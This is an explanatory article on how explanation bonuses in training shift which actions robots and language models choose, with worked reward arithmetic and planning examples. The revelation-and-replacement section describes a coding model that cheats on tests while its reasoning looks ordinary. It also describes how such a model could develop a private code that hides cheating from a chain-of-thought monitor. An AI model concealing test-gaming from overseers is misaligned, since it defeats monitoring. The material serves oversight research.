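# How rewarding explainability changes which actions a trained agent selects

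## What does it mean to reward an agent for being explainable?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that chooses actions to achieve a goal. Designers can train an agent both to do its task well and to act in ways that people find easy to understand, check or justify. Sometimes the best action for the task is a poor choice for explainability.

*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a robot that has to photograph a particular spot in a damaged building while a commander directs it from outside. The commander's map predates the damage. Rubble has since blocked some passages and fallen walls have opened others, so the route the commander expects no longer exists. The robot can take an efficient route through a new opening, but it must then report three changes to the map before the commander can see why the route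 is a good one. Or it can clear the rubble from a corridor and go that way, which takes more work but requires reporting only one change. The extra work may be worth it if the radio link is poor or the commander is busy.

That robot computes its plan from explicit models of the building and of the commander's beliefs. Many other agents learn what to do from rewards, so their choice of route depends on what their designers reward.

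### Basic terms

An action is anything the agent can do at a given moment, such as turning left or submitting an answer. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each situation. A policy can specify a single action or assign a probability to each available action.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy so that actions that led to higher reward become more likely. The task reward is the part given for success at the task, such as delivering a parcel or answering a question correctly. An explanation bonus is an additional part given for being easy to explain, check or justify. The designer weights the two and adds them together, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total. After weighting, a point of bonus counts exactly as much as a point of task reward, so the agent can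 give up one to gain the other.

For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is what the model writes next or the command it issues. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, treat this text as an intermediate product, which training shapes because it helps the model reach a high-reward output. It happens to be in ordinary language, so people can read it. They point out that this can make the chain of thought look like a complete account of the model's computation when it may not be.

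### Four things a bonus can pay for

"Explainable" is a loose term. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) complained that planning research used "explicable", "legible", "predictable" and "transparent" with overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings. For training, it is useful to sort these terms by what the designer must measure to calculate the reward bonus.

A designer can reward actions whose purpose is obvious. In an example from *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025), a robot arm reaches for one of two objects standing side by side. The straight path is efficient, but an onlooker cannot tell early on which object the arm is heading for. A path that curves away early is longer but reveals the target sooner. Roboticists call this property legibility, and the term "action legibility" distinguishes it from the legibility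 of a text. The usual score is the probability that an observer assigns to the true goal, averaged over the motion with extra weight on the early moments. Researchers have already used reinforcement learning to optimise legibility scores directly, as *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) notes.

A designer can also reward plans that match what people expect, a property called explicability. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) defines it by the distance between the agent's plan and the nearest plan the observer would have expected, measured by differences in cost or in the actions used. The smaller the distance, the higher the score. In one example, a robot has an arm that sticks out. An observer expects it to go straight to its goal, but its arm might hit a wall on that route. A detour suits the robot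 better but looks like a mistake to the observer. The score therefore depends on how the observer pictures the robot, whether or not that picture is accurate.

That picture can also change while the observer watches. In *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021), a robot collects valuables from a building with a fire in it, watched by a supervisor who at first expects it to take the shortest path. The robot's first move suggests to the supervisor that it is avoiding the fire. From then on, a shortcut past the flames would confuse the supervisor, even though it is part of the optimal plan, so the explicable plan takes a slightly less efficient route around them.

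Explicability and action legibility can conflict. The early curve that reveals the robot arm's goal also departs from the path that people expect, and *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) warns that exaggerated motion can make a goal clearer but the movement less predictable. A designer who asks for "understandable" motion still has to choose between explicability and legibility.

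When the agent produces text, the bonus can depend on whether a judge, either a person or another model, accepts its written justification. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, the prover, to solve grade-school mathematics problems. Its reward combined the correctness of the answer with a "convincingness" score from a smaller model, the verifier, which read the written solution and estimated whether the answer was right. Their goal was checkability, which means that the verifier accepts correct solutions and that no prover of the same class can get it to accept an incorrect one. The second condition is necessary because a verifier that accepted everything would meet the first. The resulting prover was less accurate than one they trained for correctness alone, a loss they call a legibility tax.

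The remaining option is to reward a policy for being simple enough to read in full. A neural network stores its policy in many numerical weights that nobody can read as a rule, but a small decision tree ("if the obstacle is closer than a metre, turn; otherwise continue") fits on a page. The designer can reward short trees or penalize every branch. The reader can then inspect the rule in advance, for every situation at once, without watching particular actions or grading particular texts.

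### Legible, faithful and persuasive explanations

A written justification is legible if a reader can easily follow it and check it for errors. It is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the answer or action. It is persuasive if the judge accepts it.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) uses the equation 2x + 5 = 15 as an example, and the same equation can show that the three differ. Suppose a model receives the equation with a note in which a teacher suggests that the answer is 5. The model copies the 5 from the note, then writes that subtracting 5 from both sides gives 2x = 10 and that halving gives x = 5. The text is legible, because anyone who knows school algebra can check that these steps are correct. It is also unfaithful, because the answer came from the note.

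Now suppose the note suggests 10. The model copies that too and supports it with a page of confident prose. Midway through, it moves the 5 across the equation without changing its sign, giving 2x = 20. A reader in a hurry may well find the page persuasive and accept the wrong answer, but would probably have caught the same slip on a short line by itself. Legibility therefore makes an explanation of a wrong answer less persuasive. A judge who misses the slip gives the bad page the same bonus as a good one. An explanation can also be faithful without being legible, as a complete record of every multiplication inside the network would be, and then it is of no use to the reader.

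The equation is a toy example, but the gap between faithful and plausible text is well documented. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects studies in which a model's reasoning text left out factors that had affected its answer. More generally, it points out that a text can describe a valid way to reach a solution without describing how the model reached it. The gap is harder to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the conclusions of these tests can vary across tasks and models.

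Sreedharan and colleagues describe a simple version of such a test, which they call soundness. If a lender's system gives lack of collateral as its reason for refusing a loan, it should approve the loan once the applicant provides collateral. They also warn against training a system end to end to produce explanations that make users happy, since users can be satisfied with misleading explanations that tell them what they want to hear.

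How much faithfulness matters depends on what the explanation is for. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish explainability from legibility. Explainability means giving an account of how the model reasoned, whether or not the reasoning was correct. Legibility means letting a reader verify the answer, regardless of how the model reached it. They compare legibility to the written opinions of courts, which set out clear support for a decision. Either property can exist without the other, and they argue that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings.

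For a mathematics problem, it is reasonable to reward a checkable answer even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached it, because a sound proof is sound regardless of what prompted it. This is harder to justify when an overseer reads the chain of thought to find out what an agent is doing. If a coding agent has found a way to pass its tests without solving the problem, a tidy argument for the code may hide this from the overseer. Anwar and colleagues state that a model's reasoning helps a monitor only while it stays coupled to what the model does. A bonus for checkable answers therefore rewards something different from a bonus for honest accounts of reasoning, even when both are scores on a piece of text.

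### Why designers want such bonuses

Some of the reasons for wanting an agent to be explainable are the same ones people have for asking each other for explanations. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that people will regard high-stakes decisions as fair only if they can contest them, and that explanations help people notice failures the designers did not anticipate. In robotics, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier work in which legible motion improved people's trust in robots and their sense of safety, and led them to give more informative feedback.

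For language models, the concern is oversight. Kirchner and colleagues consider future systems that exceed human ability, and their example is sorting code that is highly efficient but hard for a person to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes monitoring written reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety.

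Another, more mundane reason is that people may be unable to use a solution that departs too far from what they know. In *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017) describe how the delivery company built ORION, a program that plans routes for its drivers. Early laboratory tests indicated savings, but on the road the routes followed no consistent pattern from day to day and took no account of how workers had loaded the van. After several months, the team concluded that drivers could not use them. The next version put soft limits on how far each customer could move from their usual place in the delivery order. UPS later deployed the system across the United States and expected it to save $300–400 million a year.

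ORION is only a partial parallel, because it is an optimiser, not a trained agent, and faulty map data also contributed to the early failure. Still, its designer built people's expectations into the objective, and this changed the routes it produced.

Sreedharan and colleagues report the view that if AI systems become more intelligent than people, requiring them to explain themselves will only hold them back. Whether a bonus for explainability has that effect depends on how the agent earns it. The agent can explain the same choice better, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation, or make a different choice that is easier to explain, which they call replacement. In the damaged building, the robot uses revelation if it takes the efficient route and clearly reports all three changes to the map, and replacement if it clears the rubble.

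Both robots would earn a bonus, and the designer could not tell from the bonus alone which one training had produced. One does the task as well as before and is easier to follow. The other has a new policy, which may be better if the old one relied on something the robot could not have justified, or may simply be worse at the task.

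## How can a bonus on the explanation change the action?

A judge who grades only the explanation can still affect the action, because the agent chooses what it will have to explain. Let s stand for the situation, a for the action and e for the explanation that goes with it. The agent's total reward is

R(s,a) + λB(s,a,e)

where R is the task reward, B is the explanation bonus and λ (lambda) is the weight that the designer puts on the bonus. With λ at zero, the agent trains on the task alone.

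The explanation appears only in the bonus term. Once the agent has settled on an action, it does best by attaching whichever explanation earns the largest bonus for that action. Call that largest bonus b(s,a). Choosing the best pair of action and explanation then comes to the same thing as choosing the action that maximises

R(s,a) + λb(s,a).

The formula no longer contains the explanation, so it is now an ordinary reward for actions. Each action earns its task reward plus a bonus that depends on how well the agent could justify it. In a task with many steps, R and b are the totals the agent can expect from that point on.

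### The switching weight

Suppose the robot in the damaged building earns a task reward of 10 for the efficient route and 9 for clearing the rubble from the corridor. The bonus runs from 0 to 1. The robot's best report on the three map changes that support the efficient route scores 0.4, and its best report on the single change that supports clearing the corridor scores 0.9. With the bonus weighted by λ, the totals are 10 + 0.4λ for the efficient route and 9 + 0.9λ for the corridor.

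By moving to the corridor, the robot gives up 1 point of task reward and gains 0.5 of bonus. This pays once 0.5λ exceeds 1, so the robot switches when λ passes 2. At λ = 1 the efficient route still wins by 10.4 to 9.9, and at λ = 3 it loses by 11.2 to 11.7. For any two actions where one is better for the task and the other is easier to explain,

switching weight = (gap in task reward) ÷ (gap in best available bonus).

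The choice depends only on the gaps between the routes' scores, so a judge who adds 0.1 to every score doesn't change it. But if the robot gets better at explaining the efficient route, and its best report on the three map changes rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the switching weight rises from 2 to 10. A robot that is better at explaining difficult choices therefore keeps making them even when the explanation bonus has a larger weight.

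That protection depends on the robot finding the better report during training. If it has only found the report that scores 0.4, it uses that score to compare the routes and may abandon the efficient one. It then seldom takes that route, so it gets little practice at explaining it.

The same arithmetic limits how much task reward the robot gives up. It gives up reward only if λ times the extra bonus is at least as large as the loss. Since the bonus cannot exceed 1, the loss cannot exceed λ, so at λ = 0.5 the robot never gives up more than half a point, whatever routes the building offers. If the designer gives a bonus at every step of a long task, the limit depends on the sum of the bonuses and may be much higher.

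With more than two routes, raising λ can only move the robot towards routes with an equal or higher bonus and an equal or lower task reward, but the change need not be gradual. For example, a compromise route with a task reward of 9.4 and a bonus of 0.6 would beat the efficient route only when λ is above 3, and the corridor only when λ is below about 1.3, so the robot would never take it. A designer who raises λ slowly, hoping for a modest shift, may see no change at first and then a large one.

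In actual training, the switch is more gradual, because many methods penalise the agent for moving away from its starting policy. Kirchner and colleagues used a small penalty of this kind in their work on checkable mathematics. With the usual form of the penalty, the best policy multiplies each action's starting probability by e^(total reward ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. The bonus therefore changes behaviour even well below the switching weight. If the robot starts out equally likely to take the efficient route or the corridor and β is 1, it ends up taking the corridor 27% of the time at λ = 0, 38% at λ = 1, 50% at λ = 2 and 62% at λ = 3.

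### Paying the bonus only on success

A designer might hope to avoid all this by giving the bonus only when the agent succeeds at the task. Kirchner and colleagues tried such a reward. A correct solution received the verifier's score, and an incorrect one received a fixed −2, however convincing it was. Practically every score the verifier gave was higher than −2, so correct solutions almost always received more reward than incorrect ones.

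But the agent has to choose a method before it knows whether the method will work. Suppose a model can solve problems with a compressed method that succeeds 80% of the time, and the judge accepts half of the correct solutions it produces. A textbook method succeeds 70% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct solutions. A success earns 1, plus λ if the judge accepts it, and a failure earns nothing. The expected rewards are:

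- compressed method: 0.8(1 + 0.5λ) = 0.8 + 0.4λ
- textbook method: 0.7(1 + 0.9λ) = 0.7 + 0.63λ

The textbook method earns more reward on average once λ exceeds 0.1 ÷ 0.23, or about 0.43. The model then fails on an extra tenth of its problems, even though it never receives a bonus for a failure. If the designer gave the bonus regardless of success, the threshold would be 0.25, so requiring success raises the threshold but doesn't remove it. A 2-point penalty for each failure raises it further, to about 1.3.

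The condition does rule out the worst cases. Suppose a method never succeeds, but the judge accepts its solutions 90% of the time. With an unconditional bonus, it overtakes the compressed method once λ passes 2, but with the conditional bonus it gets no reward at any λ. However large λ is, a method with 90% acceptance has to succeed more than 44% of the time to overtake the compressed method.

If the agent knows in advance which methods will succeed, the condition works completely. The agent never accepts a failure to earn the bonus, and picks the most explainable method that works. The condition can fail when the agent is uncertain which methods will succeed, and this uncertainty is greatest on hard problems.

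### When the choice stays the same

If the agent can explain every action equally well, b(s,a) is the same for all of them and cancels out of the comparison. The bonus then improves the explanation without changing the action. The bonus also cancels if a gullible judge gives every explanation full marks, but then the agent has no reason to explain well. Finally, the bonus doesn't change the choice, whatever its weight, if the best action for the task is also the easiest to explain.

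Another exception comes from work on reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. These rewards can mislead an agent if it can collect them by going in circles. If the robot earned a point each time it entered a room that the commander's map shows correctly, it could keep earning points by stepping in and out of the doorway. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for a remedy, which is that the extra rewards around any loop should add up to zero, ignoring discounting.

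Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this into a theorem in 1999. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent scales down rewards for each step of delay. Roughly, the robot collects the value of a room when it enters and pays it back when it leaves.

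This is harmless because the extra rewards mostly cancel when added up over a whole run. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The next contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, and its last term cancels the first term of the step before. The cancelling continues to the end. If the potential is zero where the task finishes, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends only on where the agent started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. This proves the theorem that a policy is optimal with the extra rewards exactly when it is optimal without them. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note that the ranking of all the other policies stays the same too.

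The converse of the theorem is that any extra reward without this form does harm in at least one environment, according to Brown University's slides. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular environment, such as one where all actions are equally explainable. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by characterising all changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

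An explanation bonus rarely fits the potential-based shaping formula, because it depends on the action and the text, and the agent keeps the bonus. A designer could make it fit by subtracting every point of bonus later, but a clear explanation would then receive the same total as a muddled one. Potential-based shaping preserves the choice of action by removing any lasting reward for explaining well, so it cannot encourage better explanations unless the task reward already favours them.

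Potential-based shaping can still affect how quickly an agent learns. In the lecture's example, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and loses reward only when the pole falls. A potential based on the pole's angle penalizes tipping before the pole falls, so the agent gets feedback earlier. A badly chosen potential wastes exploration and slows learning, but the optimal policy stays the same. Other kinds of extra reward don't guarantee this. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that pursue exploration bonuses at the expense of the task, and proposes a method to prevent it.

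### Shared weights and reasoning that comes first

A language model usually produces its explanations and its actions with the same weights. Training that improves the explanations changes those weights, which can change the model's actions even if no reward favours different actions.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that training Qwen3-8B to describe its own behaviour also changed that behaviour. They gave the model multiple-choice questions that included a hint such as "Hint: A", and recorded its answers with and without the hint. They then trained it to describe how its answer would change if they removed the hint. The training examples described the model's original behaviour and never asked it to answer the questions differently, but its answers still drifted. Adding a penalty for departing from the original answers reduced the drift but did not eliminate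 it. They found the same pattern when the model judged people's conduct in Reddit posts and when it decided whether to refuse requests.

The researchers also looked for a link inside the model by copying internal activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes, from its processing of one question into its processing of another. Copies that changed the answer tended to change the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89 across the positions they tested, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The penalised model thus appears to use much of the same computation to answer and to explain. Where its new answers differed from the old ones on the hint task, its explanations fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time.

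This is evidence that explanation training can change a model's choices, but not that it makes them more explainable. Guo and colleagues trained the model to imitate fixed examples, with no bonus for picking an action that is easy to describe. The change they observed could go in any direction, so a designer would have to measure it case by case.

The other route runs through the order of writing. When a model reasons before it acts, the text it has written is part of the input for its action. Anwar and colleagues express this by averaging over chains of thought. The probability of an output o, given a prompt x, is

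P(o | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(o | x, z)

where z is a chain of thought and the sum runs over all the chains the model might write. A bonus on the reasoning changes P(z | x), the probability of writing each chain. The overall probability of the output can then change even if P(o | x, z), the step from a given chain to an output, stays exactly as it was.

Suppose a coding model writes correct code 90% of the time after careful reasoning and 20% of the time after reasoning that looks for a shortcut. If it reasons carefully on a quarter of its problems, it gets 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 37.5%, of them right. Now suppose a bonus for clear reasoning raises the share of careful reasoning to three quarters. The success rate rises to 72.5%, although the way the model turns each kind of reasoning into code hasn't changed. Anwar and colleagues traced most of the improvement in one of their coding experiments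 to this kind of shift.

The shift can also reduce accuracy. A model works through a problem in its chain of thought, so requiring that text to be presentable may rule out some useful reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that this may have limited their provers' accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, attribute the lost accuracy to requiring one model to be both correct and checkable, though they add that a lack of reasoning before the written proof may be another cause.

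An explanation written after an action cannot influence that action. A bonus on the explanation can therefore change the agent's actions only through training, either because the total reward favours more explainable actions or because the same weights produce both the action and the explanation.

### Revelation and replacement

When a model reasons before it acts, revelation means that its chain of thought exposes the strategy behind unchanged behaviour, while replacement changes both the reasoning and the behaviour. Anwar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coding model that can either solve a problem or cheat by writing code that merely passes the tests it can see. Its reasoning can describe the cheating or look ordinary, which gives four combinations:

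| | Code solves the problem | Code cheats on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning looks ordinary** | Honest solution | Concealed cheating |
| **Reasoning describes cheating** | Cheating described but not carried out | Open cheating |

If a model mostly cheats and conceals it, revelation leads it to cheat openly, so an overseer who reads the reasoning can catch it. Replacement leads it to solve the task honestly instead. Both changes make the reasoning a better guide to the code, so a bonus for that property alone does not favour one over the other.

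Whether the bonus leads to revelation or replacement depends largely on how the model behaves at the start of training, because reinforcement learning strengthens things the model already does at least occasionally. If the model never describes its cheating openly, training has no open cheating to reinforce, so revelation is effectively ruled out. Replacement is likewise ruled out if the model never solves the problem honestly. Two models trained with the same bonus can therefore end up behaving quite differently.

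A designer can restrict the routes by limiting what training may change. One option is to keep the overall frequency of each output close to its original level. This limits replacement but permits revelation, since the model can keep cheating as often as before and describe it openly. However, the model can change which outputs follow a given chain of thought, as long as the overall frequencies stay about the same. It could therefore develop a private code in which innocent-looking reasoning reliably precedes cheating. The frequency limit is also hard to calculate, because it requires averaging over every chain of thought the model might write.

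Anwar and colleagues instead penalised changes in the output that follows a given chain of thought. This discourages the model from using a private code, but the model can still change its behaviour by choosing different chains of thought.

The two terms also divide up the robot's bonus. Suppose its current report on the efficient route scores 0.2, the best possible report on that route scores 0.4, and the best report on the corridor scores 0.9. Revelation can raise the score by 0.2, and moving to the corridor can raise it by a further 0.5. Better reporting doesn't reduce task reward, so it increases total reward at any positive λ. The further move to the corridor increases total reward only when λ is above the switching weight of 2. A positive λ below 2 would give the designer the better report on the efficient route, provided training finds it.

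### Rewarding one measurable task among several

Economists faced a similar problem in designing pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests measured. The paper also mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave students test answers in 1989 to improve a performance rating.

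In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, and the employer sees only imperfect measurements of the results. The employee receives a fixed wage plus a set rate for each unit of measured performance. Suppose the employer can measure one task and not the other. Leaving aside risk and measurement error, the best rate for the measured task is

v₁ − d × v₂

where v₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, v₂ is the value of the same amount of effort on the unmeasured task, and d is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If v₁ is 1, v₂ is 2 and d is one half, the best rate is zero, even though the measured task is worth doing. If d is larger, the best rate is negative. If the tasks help each other, d is negative and the employer should pay more than v₁. An explanation bonus would fall into that last category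 if writing clearly also helped a model to reason correctly.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give a stronger result for a contractor who renovates a house. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless to the homeowner without some of that care, and the contractor will willingly do some work for a fixed wage. Then the best contract of this type has no bonus for punctuality. The contractor finds an hour of effort equally hard on any task, so any bonus would lead them to spend every hour on finishing on time.

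Unlike a contractor, a trained agent has no willingness to work apart from what earlier training gave it, so a designer cannot simply replace the task reward with a fixed wage. The switching weight also does not depend on limited effort, because the robot switches routes in response to the different bonus on each route.

Here too, the task reward usually covers only part of what the designer wants. Tests check a program on some inputs and may not cover its security, and the robot's reward may leave out the risk that clearing rubble will bring down a wall. The switching weight is calculated from the bonus and the measured loss in task reward, which is one point for the robot. If the corridor is also more dangerous, the true loss is larger, but neither the task reward nor the bonus includes the extra danger.

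Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong incentives for the first worker cannot draw effort away from tasks that the employer cannot measure. Kim and Lee similarly use one language model to find the answer and train another to keep that answer while rewriting the solution so that a weaker model can check it.

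## What does an agent give up when its actions must make sense to an observer?

Planning research clearly shows robots switching from efficient actions to explainable ones. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions from a starting point to a goal. It computes how efficient each plan is, and some planners also compute how long an explanation each plan needs. Researchers can then measure how much efficiency the robot gave up for a shorter explanation.

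### Two models of the same task

A planner uses a model of the task that contains the starting situation, the goal and the available actions. For each action, the model lists the conditions that must hold beforehand, the effects and the cost. The optimal plan is the sequence of actions that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost.

People who watch a robot have their own model of its task, and that model may be wrong. For example, a commander may be relying on an old map of a damaged building. The robot's optimal plan can then look like a mistake.

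Sreedharan and colleagues describe how an agent can deal with this mismatch by either conforming to the observer's expectations or changing them. In explicable planning, the agent looks for a plan it can carry out that is close to the optimal plan in the observer's model. In model reconciliation, the agent keeps its own optimal plan and sends the observer corrections until that plan is optimal in the observer's model too. An explanation is a list of these corrections, such as "the passage between these two rooms is now open", and its length is the number of corrections.

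An explanation need not list every difference between the agent's model and the observer's. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), 22 people played the robot and annotated a teammate's faulty map to justify a route. When the instructions were only to show that the route was correct and optimal, most explanations listed every difference. When the instructions also asked for as little information as possible, most gave the shortest list that was enough to show this. The number of corrections is therefore a reasonable measure of an explanation's length when communication must be kept to a minimum. It probably leaves something out, since many participants also wrote notes in their own words.

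### Trading detours against explanations

The robot in the damaged building runs a planner called MEGA, short for Multi-model Explanation Generation Algorithm. In their 2017 work, Chakraborti and colleagues designed it to choose the plan and the explanation together. It minimises

explanation length + α × (plan cost − cost of the optimal plan)

where both costs come from the robot's own model. The plan must also be optimal in the observer's model once the observer has made the corrections, so the robot cannot save effort by leaving the observer puzzled.

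In the formula, α (alpha) weights the extra plan cost, not the explanation length. Dividing by α gives the extra plan cost plus 1/α times the explanation length, so 1/α corresponds to λ, the weight on the explanation bonus. A low α therefore means a strong preference for short explanations.

The efficient route through the building needs three corrections, and clearing the rubble needs one. If clearing the rubble takes c more units of work than the efficient route, the two plans score 1 + αc and 3 respectively, where α is the weight on extra work. The robot chooses the plan with the lower score, so it clears the rubble whenever α is below 2/c. When c is 4, it clears the rubble if α is below 0.5 and takes the efficient route if α is above 0.5.

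Even at α = 0, the robot must send one correction, because the commander expects it to use a passage that no longer exists. Earlier explicable planners could not send such corrections. They looked for the plan closest to the observer's expectations, which the observer might still not understand.

A more extreme example involves a Mars rover and a Martian who has been spying on it. The rover has been upgraded to carry all its samples at once, but the Martian thinks it is still the older, very cautious machine. The rover needs only one action to photograph a target from where it stands, but the Martian expects six: collect soil, transmit the soil data, empty the store, collect rock, transmit the rock data and take the picture. At α = 0, the rover performs all six. Justifying the efficient plan can take up to six corrections to the Martian's beliefs, depending on the problem. In the test problems,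 the planner chose the efficient plan and its shortest explanation at about α = 1.

An agent can sometimes make its actions easier to explain without doing its task any worse. Earlier methods for model reconciliation chose an optimal plan first and then looked for the shortest explanation of it. If several plans are equally good for the task, MEGA can pick the one that needs the fewest corrections to the observer's model.

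Chakraborti and colleagues also report average costs and explanation lengths for three kinds of plan in a simulated search task. The last column gives each plan's score under the MEGA formula, assuming an optimal cost of 5.5.

| Plan | Average cost to the robot | Average number of corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 8.5 | 1 | 1 + 3α |
| Explicable | 16 | 0 | 10.5α |

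The optimal plan has the lowest score when α is above 0.5, the balanced plan when α is between about 0.13 and 0.5, and the fully explicable plan when α is below about 0.13. Moving from the optimal plan to the balanced one raises the plan cost by 3 units and removes 1.5 corrections, or 2 units per correction. Removing the last correction adds another 7.5 units, most of the total increase, and brings the plan cost to almost three times that of the optimal plan.

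These switching points are only illustrative, because the averages come from different sets of problems (124 for the optimal plans, 25 for the balanced ones and 40 for the explicable ones). If the maps for the explicable plans needed longer routes, part of the gap between 5.5 and 16 comes from the maps rather than the choice of plan. A proper estimate would compare all three plans on each map.

MEGA also assumes that the robot knows the observer's model and that the observer can work out the optimal plan in it. The search is slow because every set of corrections creates a new planning problem. It took more than an hour and a half on one bartending problem with ten differences between the models. But the planner only has to search once for each problem, and can then use the results to find the best plan for any α.

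### What the observers noticed

To see how people respond to this trade-off, the researchers had 27 people play the commander in an online game. Each player saw 12 maps with a marked route on each and judged whether the route was optimal or merely workable. Players earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could ask for an explanation, which deducted 5 points.

Players asked for explanations much less often when the plan was explicable. But they asked about balanced plans roughly as often as optimal ones, since both looked suboptimal on their maps. The robot's extra work on a balanced plan therefore shortened its answers without reducing the number of questions. Shorter answers are useful if the radio link is poor, but less useful if the commander is too busy to ask.

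Players still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was explicable, and so already optimal on their own map. The scoring encouraged this, because a right answer earned 70 points more than a wrong one, while requesting an explanation deducted only 5. Anyone less than about 93% sure of their answer would therefore score higher on average by requesting an explanation that settled the matter. The researchers had also warned players of a 400-point penalty for approving a route that the robot could not follow, although the game contained no such routes. Chakraborti and colleagues add that people are not perfect planners and may fail to recognise an optimal route. The players also seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other, so a single value of α may not suit everyone.

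The sample was small, and 22 of the 27 players were men. The game measured requests for explanations but did not test whether the kind of plan affected how well a commander and a robot would do together.

Conforming to expectations can also leave the observer with a false belief. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* describes an experiment with a simulated taxi that had to collect four guests for a convention. Distant guests paid double. The researchers told 60 participants that it was early morning, which suggested light traffic, but traffic was actually heavy and only the taxi knew. Each participant watched one of three schedules, one pick-up at a time:

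| Schedule | Payoff | Explicability score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 5.2 | 0.123 |
| Explicable | −2.4 | 0.161 |
| Active explicable | 4.2 | 0.143 |

The explicable schedule, the one observers most expected, collected all four distant guests, which would have been the best choice in light traffic. It was the least profitable schedule, losing money, and the most misleading, because it convinced participants that the roads were clear. The active explicable schedule, which accounted for how observers change their minds as they watch, collected one distant guest and then three nearby ones, and participants inferred from this that traffic was heavy. It achieved about half of the explicable schedule's gain in explicability with 13% of its loss in payoff. The comparison is rough because each schedule had only 20 participants.

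### Motion that reveals the goal

An observer with a perfectly accurate model of the task may still not know what the robot is trying to do. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two inferences that people make about movement. People who know the goal can predict the motion, and motion is predictable if it matches what they expect, much as a plan is explicable if the observer expects it. People can also infer the goal from the motion they see, and action legibility measures this second inference.

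*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the difference between predictable and legible motion to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual hand, which is what anyone who knows them would expect, but they write more carefully when someone else has to read the page.

Their mathematical model assumes that the observer expects efficient motion and considers a path exponentially less likely the more it costs. Suppose a robot's hand has moved from its start S to a point Q. The probability that its goal is G is then proportional to

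P(G) × e^(−C − V(Q,G)) ÷ e^(−V(S,G))

where P(G) is the probability that the observer gave to G beforehand, C is the cost of the path so far, and V(Q,G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G. Rescaling makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

The cost so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels. If all the goals were equally likely at the start, only V(S,G) − V(Q,G) matters, which is how much closer the hand has come to each goal. For example, suppose two cups stand near each other, each 10 units from the hand, and cost is distance. The robot's goal is the right-hand cup.

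- If the hand moves 3 units straight towards the right-hand cup, it is 7 units from that cup and about 7.3 from the other. The observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of 57%.
- If it swings out to the right, it can reach a point 7.5 units from the right-hand cup and 8.5 from the other. The probability is then 73%.

The swing makes the whole path at least 0.64 units (about 6%) longer and raises the observer's confidence from 57% to 73% at this early stage. It makes the robot slightly worse at reaching for the cup, and the observer's confidence rises only because the other cup now seems less likely to be the target.

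Dragan and Srinivasa generate such paths by starting with the efficient one and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the legibility score. The results exaggerate the movement much as an animator would, although the program contains no rule about exaggeration. The path swings wider when the goals are closer together. With three goals side by side, however, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because a swerve in either direction would suggest a neighbouring goal. Making a path more legible can also make it less safe. When the researchers added an obstacle, the program moved the path much closer to it than an observer would expect, to make the goal clear.

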